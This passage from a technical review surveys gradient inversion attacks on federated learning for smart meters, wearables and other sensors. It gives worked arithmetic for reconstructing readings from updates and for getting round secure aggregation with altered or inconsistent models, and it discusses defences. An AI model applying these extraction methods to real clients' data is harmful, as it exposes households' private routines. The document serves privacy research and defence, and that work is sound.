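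With one CIFAR-10 image per update, the extra embeddings raised the PSNR of GIAS from 15.8 to 25.9 dB and its SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. On faces at 128 × 128 pixels, the PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB, and the people were recognizable in the reconstructions. Lowering the rank to 16 did not remove the gain. Both versions of the attack used the same generator, so the generator alone can't explain the difference. The attack also worked on handwritten characters with a generator trained on photographs, where the PSNR rose from 11.3 to 22.1 dB. The embeddings helped two older attacks that search without a generator much less, and one lost some PSNR, so the attack seems to need both the generator and the embeddings.

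The familiar conditions weakened it all the same:

| Condition (CIFAR-10, with the extra embeddings) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 image, 1 step | 25.9 | 0.79 |
| 4 images, 1 step | 21.0 | 0.63 |
| 16 images, 1 step | 13.7 | 0.24 |
| 32 images, 1 step | 11.8 | 0.11 |
| 16 images, 2 to 8 local steps | 13.1 to 13.6 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

In the last row, the drop in reconstruction quality comes mostly from using 16 images rather than from the extra steps, since 16 images score about the same with one step as with several. Clipping the update left the SSIM at 0.77. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 0.31, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03 but also made the trained model less accurate. When four clients with one image each used secure aggregation, the attack on their sum still reached an SSIM of 0.59. With four images each, it fell to 0.25. Summing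 over four clients protects the images roughly as well as making the batch four times as large, which is little protection when batches are tiny.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture before training and follows the protocol from then on. This stretches the term, since the server deliberately picks a design that leaks. A client would have trouble objecting to the design because the extra embeddings slightly improve accuracy (from 84.4 to 85.0% on a dataset of cars). Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check the model for tampering, but that check would find nothing wrong here. Valadi and colleagues reach their reassuring conclusion for most of their models at a higher resolution, assuming a server that neither chooses the model with an attack in mind nor uses a learned prior. The two sets of results are compatible, but an operator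 who relies on the reassuring one has to trust whoever designed the model.

### A hospital pilot in Sweden

These disagreements have already affected a real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients would be readmitted after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project and concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, which gradient inversion could expose. It acknowledged that such an attack is not trivial, but thought the attack could still reconstruct one participant's private information. Valadi and colleagues say the project was not extended as a result, despite its promise for patients. They think the official attitude has since softened. A Swedish government inquiry in 2026 described federated learning and similar techniques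 as ways to share data responsibly, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

Valadi and colleagues present the case as a warning against abandoning useful projects out of exaggerated fear. But they tested images, and they concede that their results may not carry over to tables of patient data, which the hospitals' model used. For tables, the evidence suggests that the fear is not exaggerated, at least when a client sends a single gradient from a network with a fully connected first layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 records in that setting. A hospital that takes many local steps on thousands of patients would be much harder to attack. So IMY's worry was reasonable in principle, and whether it applied to this pilot depended on the first layer, the batch size and the number of local steps. Secure aggregation would not have resolved the worry,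 because it cannot hide two participants' updates from each other.

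## Reconstructing sensor readings, and how device limits change the attack

Most of the evidence on gradient inversion comes from images, but electricity meters record time series. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first study of the attack on time series. In their main example, smart meters jointly train a model to forecast electricity use. Each meter cuts its history into windows and trains the model to predict the second part of a window (the targets) from the first (the observations). If readings come every 15 minutes and each part covers a day, a window holds 96 observations and 96 targets, and the attacker tries to reconstruct all 192 values. The attacker doesn't have to work out whose readings they are, because each meter's update comes from one household.

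Someone attacking an image classifier can usually recover the label from the gradient first and then search only for the image. This shortcut depends on the cross-entropy loss. Forecasting models use a regression loss, usually squared error, and their target is a series of numbers, so the attacker has to search for the observations and targets together.

The cosine distance works well for images but causes problems here because it ignores the gradient's size. Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 and the true reading is 0.7, an error of −0.2. An attacker who has the right observations but guesses a target of 0.9 gets an error of −0.4. With a squared-error loss, this doubles every number in the gradient but leaves its direction unchanged, so the cosine distance is 0 for both targets.

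Meijer and colleagues measure the damage with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). For N true readings Sᵢ and reconstructions Ŝᵢ it is

sMAPE = (1/N) · Σᵢ 2·|Sᵢ − Ŝᵢ| / (|Sᵢ| + |Ŝᵢ|)

sMAPE runs from 0 for a perfect copy to 2. It averages the errors of individual readings. Reconstructing 0.44 when the true value is 0.40 gives an error of 0.095, and reconstructing 0.20 gives 0.67. Because the measure is relative, reconstructing 0.01 instead of 0.02 also gives 0.67, so a trivial miss on a low reading at night counts as much as a large one in the evening. In their test on a small, fully connected network, Geiping's cosine attack reconstructed the observations almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of the targets had an sMAPE between 0.21 and 1.30, depending on the dataset.

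Image priors also suit sensor data poorly. The total variation penalty favours smooth images, but a household's electricity load jumps when someone turns on an oven. On one electricity dataset, Geiping's attack without the penalty reconstructed the observations with an sMAPE of 0.002. A light penalty on the observations raised that error to 0.029. A stronger penalty on the targets cut their error from 0.094 to 0.009 but raised the error on the observations to 0.797.

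### How TS-Inverse works

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server running FedSGD, so it sees one gradient per client, computed on one batch. It knows the model, the loss, the window lengths, the batch size and the learning rate, as such a server normally would. It also needs an auxiliary dataset that resembles the clients' data, which is the demanding assumption. In the experiments, this was a held-out part of the dataset the clients' data came from. A utility with detailed readings from some of its customers could have similar data, but an outside company hired to run the server might not.

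1. Before the attack, the server runs auxiliary windows through the forecasting model and records the gradients. It trains a second network to turn a gradient into a set of quantiles for each reading, at the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Between the outer two, 80% of the values should fall.
2. When a client's gradient arrives, the server feeds it to this network and gets a plausible range for every reading.
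3. The server then searches for a window whose gradient matches the client's, as in the image attacks, but it measures the mismatch by adding up the absolute differences (the L1 distance). Unlike the cosine, this takes the gradient's length into account.
4. It adds penalties for windows that don't look like load data. In the main experiments the search runs for 5,000 rounds.

The second network learns its quantiles from the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates unequally. At the 0.9 level, predicting 0.1 too low gives a loss of 0.09 and predicting 0.1 too high gives a loss of 0.01, so the prediction settles where about nine in ten true values lie below it.

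Step 4 has three separately weighted penalties. The quantile penalty applies only to the amount by which a reading falls outside its range. The periodicity penalty is the average absolute difference between readings one period apart, for example at the same time on consecutive days. The trend penalty measures how far readings depart from a straight line fitted to the window. It is an odd choice for household load because it penalizes peaks and a flat line incurs no penalty, but it did lower the error on the electricity data.

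For a single window, the server can calculate the targets without any search. It needs a fully connected last layer and a squared-error loss averaged over the F targets. The gradient for the bias of output i is then (2/F)·(ŷᵢ − yᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the forecast and yᵢ the target. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the layer's input, as it did for the first layer in the previous section. The layer's known weights turn that input into the forecast, and

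yᵢ = ŷᵢ − (F/2) · ∂L/∂bᵢ

If a layer has one input, one output, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and the update contains gradients of −0.24 for the weight and −0.40 for the bias, the server can calculate the reading directly. The input is −0.24 / −0.40 = 0.6, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the target is 0.4 − 0.5 × (−0.40) = 0.6. This fails only if the forecast was exactly right. With two windows in the batch, the bias gradient is only the average of their errors, so the server has to search for the readings again.

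### Results by model and dataset

Meijer and colleagues tested three electricity datasets and one of air quality. The table gives the sMAPE for one window per update, without the exact calculation of the targets. FCN is a network of three fully connected layers. CNN slides short filters along the series, and TCN is a deeper network of the same kind with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The last two columns show the best of the earlier attacks, often one attack for the observations and a different one for the targets.

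| Model | Dataset | TS-Inverse, observations | TS-Inverse, targets | Best earlier attack, observations | Best earlier attack, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | All four | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0004 or less |
| CNN | Electricity 370 | 0.002 | Below 0.0001 | 0.002 | Below 0.0001 |
| CNN | London smart meters | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| CNN | Proprietary electricity | 0.009 | Below 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
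| CNN | Air quality | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| TCN | Electricity 370 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.158 | 0.362 |
| TCN | London smart meters | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.743 | 1.079 |
| TCN | Proprietary electricity | 0.172 | 0.021 | 0.530 | 1.028 |
| TCN | Air quality | 0.509 | 0.042 | 0.728 | 1.072 |

The FCN result is unsurprising because the network's first layer is fully connected, so with a single window in the update the server could calculate the observations by division, without a search. On the TCN, which is the better test, the error on the observations is 1.4 to 3.8 times smaller than that of the best earlier attack. This falls short of the two- to tenfold improvement that Meijer and colleagues claim, although the gain on the targets is much larger. The exact calculation recovers the TCN's targets with an error of about two millionths or less.

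Larger batches weaken the attack quickly. With the L1 distance alone on the TCN, the error on Electricity 370 observations rose from 0.08 with one window to 0.47 with two and 0.55 with four. For the London meters it rose from 0.21 to 0.28 and then 0.78. The penalties recover much of the lost accuracy on Electricity 370, where the best combination reduced the four-window error to 0.12, but on the London data the best penalty reduced it only to 0.47. Meijer and colleagues picked the penalty weights by comparing reconstructions with the true readings, over two random seeds, and the best weights differed between datasets. A real attacker would have to tune the weights on its auxiliary data. They tested no batch larger than four windows.

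Recurrent networks resisted reconstruction best. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary, with gates that decide how much of the old summary to keep. Meijer and colleagues attribute the resistance to these gates, which can let many different input series lead to the same summary. The GRU also reuses the same weights at every step, so its gradient adds up contributions from all the readings, which probably helps. With a GRU followed by a fully connected output layer, the attack still recovered the targets. With GRUs at both ends, it recovered the general trend of the inputs and targets but not the detail. The evidence is thin because it consists of plotted examples with no sMAPE scores.

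In the first of those two models, the reconstructed observations looked like the targets. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the penalties copied values from one part of the window to the other. An image generator can similarly draw a convincing dog from a label, but the problem is harder to catch in time series. A person can see that a picture is noise, whereas an invented load curve with a morning and an evening peak looks like a real one.

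### Tables and wearables

Tables of records pose the same difficulty, and *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) partly overcomes it. Its honest-but-curious server runs the gradient search many times from different random starts. Each run returns the batch in a different order, so the server matches up the rows before taking the median for each feature. Features on which the runs agree are usually correct. For categorical features such as sex or occupation, the attack searches over a set of probabilities that sum to one and picks the most probable category at the end.

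They score a reconstruction by the share of features that are correct, allowing a tolerance on continuous values. The table gives their results on census records, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an attacker who knows the labels. The random guess draws each feature's value according to its true frequencies, which a real attacker would rarely know.

| Records per update | All features correct | Random guess | Most-agreed quarter, categorical | Most-agreed quarter, continuous |
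|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 93.5% |

At 128 records the overall score was still about ten points above guessing, and the attacker could pick out a quarter of the features and expect more than 90% of them to be right. The attack also worked against FedAvg, getting 73.7% right with 32 records and 40 local steps, compared with 57.7% for guessing. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the attack to the level of guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, though smaller batches needed more noise.

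Reconstructions of continuous features were up to 30% less accurate than those of categorical ones. This is somewhat reassuring for sensor data, which is mostly continuous, but less so for a device that also records categories, such as which appliance is running or whether a door is open.

There is very little work on reconstructing readings from wearables. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024), a curious server performs membership inference but doesn't reconstruct anyone's movements. The nearest thing to an inversion experiment is in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks a network trained on smartphone motion data from 30 people, with 561 features per record and six activities. Its server is malicious and rewrites the model's weights to isolate single records, which makes it a much stronger attacker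 than the one in *TS-Inverse*. On income records, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records exactly within 11 rounds and could verify that each was genuine. On the motion data, rounding errors kept it from recovering the full set.

The advance in Diana and colleagues' attack is that it provably recovers continuous regression targets from large batches. They believe it is the first attack to provably recover such targets, but Meijer and colleagues had already shown how to do so for a batch of one.

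### Memory, batch size and model size

During training, a device has to hold more intermediate results in memory as the batch grows. A temporal convolution with 64 channels, the width in *TS-Inverse*, stores 96 × 64 numbers per layer for one window, or about 25 kilobytes. Ten such layers use almost all of a microcontroller's 256 kilobytes for a single window, so a small device may have to process one window at a time.

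The device can process 32 windows one at a time, add up the gradients and send only the total, which is what a batch of 32 would have produced (unless the model uses batch normalisation). This takes a second buffer as large as the model and 32 times the computation of a single window. The risky design is a sensor that saves storage and battery by training on each new window as it arrives and sending that gradient immediately. This differs from taking many local steps on single records, as in FedAvg, where Guo and colleagues found image reconstruction hardest.

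Smaller models protect the client better when the batch is large. In Vero and colleagues' tests with 32 records, the attack's accuracy was 89.6% against a network with three layers of 400 neurons, 79.3% against the smaller one and 44.5% against a linear model. The last figure is worse than guessing, and they call linear models "seemingly unbreakable". A linear model that forecasts one value from 48 readings has 48 weights and a bias, so its update contains 49 numbers, while 32 windows contain 1,536 readings. This makes a linear model among the safest choices for a meter with a large batch. It is among the worst with a batch of one, because the 49 numbers then cover only 48 readings and one target, and the division recovers all of them exactly.

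Nobody seems to have published an inversion attack on a model trained on a microcontroller. The networks in *TabLeak* and *TS-Inverse* are small enough to suggest what would happen on one, but all of these results come from simulated clients, without the low-precision arithmetic that microcontrollers often use.

### Compressed updates

Devices on slow links shrink their updates in several ways. Quantisation rounds each value to fewer bits, sign compression sends only each value's sign, and top-k sparsification sends only the k largest values. All three discard information, but published results differ on how much this protects the client.

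Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They found that dropping up to 10% of the gradient values had almost no effect on the attack, while dropping more than about 20% left the pictures unrecognisable. Since training can tolerate losing over 99% of the values, they called compression a practical defence. *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) cites an earlier finding that 8-bit quantisation is enough to defend against the attack, and *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) offers a proof that the search cannot converge under top-k or low-rank compression.

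Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that searches for a shrunken version of the image, which has fewer unknowns, then enlarges and cleans up the result with a network trained on public pictures. They recovered images from quantised and sparsified updates, and conclude that nobody should assume compression also protects privacy. *CENSOR* (2025) also notes that existing attacks have got past sparsification.

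Much of the disagreement comes from whether the attacker adapts. If a client drops small values and the attacker tries to match the whole update, the search wrongly looks for a record whose gradient is zero in all those places. *Learning to Invert* (2022) describes a fix that compares only the values the client sent. For sign compression, the attacker passes its own gradient through a function that squashes it towards −1 and 1 before comparing. A defence that stops an unadapted attack may therefore fail against an adapted one.

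The three kinds of compression affect the attacker's division differently. In the previous section's single-record example, readings of 0.3 and 0.8 gave weight gradients of 0.15 and 0.40 and a bias gradient of 0.5. Rounding the gradients to 8 bits gives about 0.150, 0.402 and 0.500, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient returns 0.299 and 0.803, so the rounding hardly matters. Keeping only the two largest values leaves 0.40 and 0.5, which reveals the 0.8 reading but hides the 0.3. Keeping only the signs reveals that both readings were positive, which the attacker already knew.

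Top-k sparsification seems to protect a meter's readings less than the general argument suggests. If the client scales its readings to between 0 and 1, a neuron's bias gradient is at least as large in magnitude as any of its weight gradients, and its largest weight gradients belong to the largest readings. So in a fully connected first layer, top-k tends to keep the values an attacker needs to recover the evening peak. This follows from the arithmetic for a single window of readings, but larger gradients from other layers could displace these values, and there seems to be no experiment testing this.

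Heavy sparsification could protect a small sensor model even though it fails to protect an image classifier. A forecasting network with 96 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 96 outputs has 16,608 weights and biases. Keeping 1% of them leaves 166 values, fewer than the 192 readings in a window, so the attacker can't expect to recover every reading without prior knowledge. Keeping 1% of ResNet-18 leaves about 110,000 values, far more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Error compensation, which lets training tolerate sparsification, weakens this argument because the client saves the dropped values and adds them to later updates.

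Meijer and colleagues ran the only direct test on meter data, a small one using Electricity 370 and the FCN, which is easily inverted. They don't report what share of values they pruned or how much noise they added.

| Protection | TS-Inverse, observations | TS-Inverse, targets | Learning to Invert, observations | Learning to Invert, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | 0.069 | 0.042 |
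| Pruning | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.047 |
| Sign compression | 1.049 | 1.230 | 0.324 | 0.184 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.593 | 1.179 | 0.222 | 0.231 |

Pruning barely helped. Noise and sign compression defeated the search, but the attack from *Learning to Invert*, which trains a network to reconstruct data directly from gradients, still produced a rough copy. Meijer and colleagues think this is because the network trains on protected gradients and learns to undo the protection.

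### Frozen layers

Devices can also save memory and bandwidth by starting from a pretrained model, freezing most of it and training only the last layer or two. There seems to be no study of how this affects inversion. The closest published defence is Soteria, which masks part of the gradient of one chosen layer, according to *CENSOR*.

However, the equations suggest that if the first layer is frozen, the update will no longer contain the gradients that the server divides to recover the observations. The server would get only the last layer's input, a processed summary of the window. But the exact calculation of the targets uses only the last layer, so a meter that trains only that layer, on one window at a time, would still reveal the whole target day. For an activity classifier, the same approach would reveal the label, meaning what the wearer was doing.

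### What a reconstructed hour reveals

Zaman and colleagues note that fine-grained consumption data can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use. How much it reveals depends on the interval between readings. Suppose an attacker recovers four quarter-hour readings of 0.04, 0.04, 0.55 and 0.50 kilowatt-hours. The first two correspond to about 160 watts, roughly a fridge and some devices on standby. The load then rises by about 2 kilowatts, so something like an oven or a heater came on. Someone was probably there to switch it on, although a timer would produce the same readings. In half-hourly data, a 3-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes raises the average by only 300 watts and is easy to miss.

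A single hour of readings reveals little about a household's routine, but the attack on a forecasting model recovers two days, enough to show when people get up, whether anyone is in at midday and when the house goes quiet. The reconstruction doesn't have to be accurate to show this. An sMAPE of 0.5 corresponds to readings that are off by a factor of about 1.7, and an evening peak at ten times the overnight load would still be visible if the errors were spread evenly. If each meter scales its own readings to between 0 and 1, the server doesn't get the kilowatt-hours but still gets the shape of the day, which is what shows whether people are home. Meijer and colleagues report only numerical errors and did not test whether anyone could infer occupancy from the reconstructions.

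There is no such doubt about the calculated targets, which are accurate to a few millionths. A meter that trained on its newest window every night and sent the gradient would in effect be uploading each day's readings.

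## Servers that alter the model to extract data, and the limits of secure aggregation

A malicious server can choose the model from which a client computes its update, and so can control much of what the update contains, whereas a server that only observes has to work with whatever the client sends. Geiping and colleagues, who introduced their cosine attack in *Inverting Gradients* (2020), warned in an appendix to that paper that a dishonest server could make reconstruction nearly trivial by changing the architecture, for example by putting a fully connected layer first or connecting the input directly to the end of the network.

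Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, consider the honest-but-curious assumption contrived when the party that wants the data also runs the server. Their attacker is a company that trains its model on other people's devices through an established federated-learning framework. It can choose the model's architecture and weights but can't change the code on the devices. An outside firm that trains a model on a utility's meters would be in this position. A manufacturer that also writes the meters' firmware would not need to alter the model, since it could have the meters upload their raw readings. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) presents an attack closer to this second case, in which the attacker poisons the training code that clients run.

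### Separating the records in a batch

The division used in passive attacks recovers a record exactly only if no other record activated the neuron. To separate the records, Fowl and colleagues insert a wide linear layer whose neurons all measure the same quantity, such as the average of the readings, and differ only in the threshold above which they respond. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same records, except for those that fall between the thresholds, so subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's leaves only the contribution of those records.

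Suppose a meter trains on the windows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), whose averages are 0.3 and 0.7. Neuron 1 responds to averages above 0.1 and neuron 2 to averages above 0.5. Suppose also that the loss changes with either neuron's output at a rate of 0.5 for the first window and 0.25 for the second. Neuron 1's gradients, which combine both windows, are then 0.25 and 0.40 for the weights and 0.75 for the bias. Neuron 2's are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, from the second window alone. Subtracting neuron 2's gradients from neuron 1's leaves 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50, and dividing the first two values by the third recovers the first window, (0.2, 0.4).

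The server has to know roughly how the averages are distributed, so that it can space the thresholds to spread the records evenly. Fowl and colleagues say a small amount of similar data is enough. If n records fall independently into k equally likely bins, the chance that a given record has a bin to itself is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

With 64 records and 156 bins, the expected share of records that land alone in a bin is 67%. Fowl and colleagues' formula gives just over 50%, because it treats every way of dividing 64 records among the bins as equally likely. In their experiment, they placed 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet images almost perfectly.

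They also built a version with only two bins, one of them very narrow, to catch a single record. It extracted a photograph of a minibus from a batch of 16,384 images, and the licence plate was clear enough that they blanked it out before publishing. They calculated that a server can choose the narrow bin's width so that about one record leaks every four batches, whatever the batch size.

The extra layer is easy to notice in an image model because of its size. With 128 bins, it needs about 19 million weights for ImageNet images, more than all of ResNet-18, but only 12,288 for a window of 96 sensor readings. Many sensor models already begin with a fully connected layer, so the server would only have to change that layer's weights.

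*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses "trap weights" and doesn't change the model's architecture. The server gives a random half of each neuron's weights negative values, and gives the other half the same values with the sign reversed and multiplied by a factor s below 1. With inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is usually negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. For example, if a neuron has weights −1 and 0.7, the window (0.5, 0.5) gives −0.15 and contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient, while (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.43 and does contribute. Different neurons have different random patterns, so they tend to activate on different records.

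With 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 ImageNet images, a server using trap weights recovered 45.7% of the images exactly, compared with 21.8% for a passive server that divided the gradients of an ordinary random model. The share of film reviews recovered fell from 100% at a batch size of 20 to 25.5% at 200. The attack also worked when all the images belonged to one class, a case that defeats most search-based attacks.

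Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) show in *Cutting Through Privacy* why trap weights fail on large batches of records with few features. A neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, so it can isolate a record only if that record lies on the outer edge of the batch. If each record were a single number, only the smallest and the largest could be isolated. The share of records in the interior grows as the batch gets larger and as the number of features per record falls.

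Their own attack, the hyperplane attack, gets round this by moving the boundary over several rounds:

1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same random weights but a different bias, so the neurons' boundaries are parallel and cut the input space into strips.
2. It sets the output layer so that a record contributes the same amount to every neuron it activates.
3. The client returns its gradient. Where neighbouring neurons return the same mixture, the strip between them is empty, and the server discards it.
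4. In the next round, the server places new boundaries inside the remaining strips, and it repeats this until each strip holds one record.
5. It recovers the outermost record by division, subtracts its contribution from the next mixture, and works inwards.

The server needs to know only the range of the inputs and does not need a sample of similar data. On ImageNet, the attack recovered every batch in full within 10 rounds. Diana and colleagues also tested it on the smartphone motion data that *No More Guessing* used for its later attack. The table shows the share of 4,096 motion records that each attack recovered.

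| Neurons in the first layer | Hyperplane attack, 1 round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | Trap weights, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 3.1% | 42.5% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 38.0% | 97.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 70.9% | 99.98% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.21% | 93.2% | 100% | 3.6% |

The attack requires the model to be a classifier and the client to compute one gradient over the same complete dataset in every round. A sensor that overwrites old readings or is often offline would disrupt the search, but a mains-powered gateway with a fixed history would be a good target.

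Training for several local steps only partly protects clients from these attacks. Diana and colleagues do not resolve that case, though they suggest that a server could set a tiny learning rate so that the boundaries hardly move. Fowl and colleagues adapted their layer to FedAvg and could still match about 70% of 64 images to the originals after eight local steps. Trap weights in a fully connected network recovered 58% of a client's CIFAR-10 images after one local pass and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, the reconstructions got worse with each pass.

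### Getting one client's update out of a secure sum

Secure aggregation does not stop these attacks. Fowl and colleagues point out that their layer works the same way on the combined update from ten clients with 100 records each as on the update from one client with 1,000. The server still recovers records but cannot tell whose they are, unless the content reveals it.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients in the same round. The target gets the real model, while every other client gets one whose first layer has zero weights and biases of zero or less. The ReLUs in that layer output zero for any input, so the whole gradient is zero except for the bias of the last layer, which the paper found an attacker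 can ignore. The clients run the protocol correctly and the masks cancel, but the sum is now the target's gradient, apart from that bias. Under FedAvg, the other clients return their weights unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum to recover the target's update.

This attack works equally well with ten clients or a million, takes one round per target and needs no accomplices. It also doesn't break any cryptography. The security proof for the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues covers what the server learns from the sum of given inputs, but here the server has influenced those inputs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting clients' updates as something a server can do "in the absence of secure aggregation mechanisms", but secure aggregation gives little protection against a malicious server.

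Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less visible version of the attack, the canary gradient. The server trains the target's model so that two chosen parameters get a non-zero gradient only if a particular record is in the batch, and it alters everyone else's model so that the same two parameters always get a zero gradient. The server can tell from the summed gradients whether the target holds that record. On a small image classifier, the attack was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 records.

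A server can also get round secure aggregation by filling the cohort with fake clients. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server selects one real client and gives the remaining places to devices it controls, which send zeros. This also weakens noise that the clients add jointly. If 100 clients share the job of producing noise with standard deviation σ, each adds only σ/10, so the victim is left with a tenth of the intended noise. The attack takes substantial resources but is feasible, since Google researchers once put 189 devices they controlled into the live training of Google's phone keyboard for a study.

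An identity registry can keep out fake devices only if it is independent of the server. A firm that both runs the server and issues the devices' certificates, as a manufacturer might, can certify as many fake devices as it likes.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

Non-target clients can easily notice a gradient that is zero everywhere. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients who notice this drop out of the protocol, which would leave the server with too few participants to unmask the target. This defence doesn't detect the canary attack, because two zeros among a gradient's many values are normal in a trained network.

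Alternatively, clients can check that they all received the same model. Each one signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of its copy and sends the signed hash to the others through the server, and any client that finds a mismatch aborts. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who name the IoT among the settings at risk, recommend this kind of check. It often adds a round of messages, during which devices with weak links are likely to drop out.

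Pasquini and colleagues propose a more elegant fix, which is to derive the masks from the model itself. In the earlier example, clients A and B held 5 and 9 and shared the mask 73, counting modulo 100. Suppose each now computes its mask from the shared secret and the model it received. If the models are identical, both get 73 and the sum is 14 as before. If the server sent B a different model, B might get 20 instead. A then sends 78, B sends 9 − 20 = −11, or 89, and the sum is 67, from which the server learns nothing. This fix requires no extra round, but it still relies on a trustworthy registry. It also doesn't suit asynchronous training, in which the server deliberately combines updates computed from different versions of the model. This is a drawback for sensor networks, where late updates are common.

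Checks of this kind do not stop a server that sends the same malicious model to every client. The wide linear layer attack and the hyperplane attack both work this way.

### Can a small device notice an altered model?

Valadi and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their study. One reason they give is that other researchers have shown that clients can detect altered models from the weights or gradients. How well this detection works depends on the attack.

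Boenisch and colleagues call the wide linear layer inherently detectable because many of its rows are identical. Fowl and colleagues expect that a server could shuffle the thresholds, mix in random rows and keep the layer dormant until the attack. These changes might fool a person reading the weights, but a program that compares rows would still find the duplicates once the attack began. The hyperplane attack also gives its neurons identical weights, so the same program should detect it.

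Trap weights are harder to spot. On ImageNet the best value of the factor s was 0.99, and the weights looked almost the same as an ordinary random initialisation. On handwritten digits it was 0.7, which makes the trap visible. The factor moves towards 1 as inputs get larger and contain fewer zeros, so a trap should be easier to see in a small sensor model than in an image model. Weights that look random are also suspicious once training is under way, but only a client that has kept the previous model can notice the change. A copy of the forecasting network, with its 16,608 weights, takes about 66 kilobytes, which many devices can store, but a sensor that takes part once a month has no recent copy to compare.

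*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), by Garov and colleagues, is about disguising attacks in which the server alters the model to extract data. Diana and colleagues report that its attack recovered about half the images in a batch of 512, using auxiliary data.

On small devices, lack of supervision probably limits these checks more than computing power does, because looking for duplicate rows or an all-zero gradient takes much less work than a training step. Firmware can look only for attacks that its writers knew about, and an operator may not update it for years. False alarms are another risk. Pasquini and colleagues think an all-zero gradient is very unlikely in honest training, barring numerical errors or extreme overfitting, but small gradients may well round to zero on a microcontroller with 8-bit arithmetic. There seems to be no published test of such checks on sensors or meters. In gradient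 suppression, the victim cannot detect the attack itself because it receives the honest model, so it depends on the other clients to raise the alarm.

A gateway could inspect models for the devices behind it, acting as the trusted provider that *Inverting Gradients* suggests should vet them. A gateway that relays traffic could also be the attacker if encryption ends there, since Diana and colleagues note that anyone who can intercept the traffic between client and server could carry out their attack.

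### Sums over two, ten and a thousand clients

If the clients check that they all have the same model and no fake clients take part, what the sum reveals depends on how many records went into it. The table applies the formula for records alone in their bins to a first layer of 64 neurons, as in the small forecasting network, and to one of 1,000 neurons.

| Clients in the sum | Windows per client | Windows in the sum | Recovered, 64 neurons | Recovered, 1,000 neurons |
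|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 37% | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 87% | 99% |
| 10 | 32 | 320 | 0.7% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Almost none | 37% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

These figures favour the attacker because they assume perfectly spaced thresholds and independent windows. Windows from one home resemble each other, so they would share bins more often. The only close experiment is consistent with this. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged 20 batches of 100 handwritten digits, the share that trap weights recovered fell from 54% to 2%. But even in the last row, the two-bin version could pick out a single window every few rounds.

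Secure aggregation protects most records when a thousand clients each train on many windows of data, but it hides little from a malicious server when only two or ten clients each train on a few. A small model also helps, because it gives the server fewer neurons for separating the records.

Larger cohorts also make it harder to tell whose record the server has recovered. If the server recovers a window from a sum over 1,000 unrelated meters and has no other clues, it has a one in 1,000 chance of naming the household. If the sum covers ten sensors behind one home gateway, every window belongs to the same household, so the server can identify the household without knowing which sensor recorded the window. In a factory, the sum might hide which machine a reading came from but not which company. Aggregating across many gateways avoids this problem if no one sees the total for each gateway.

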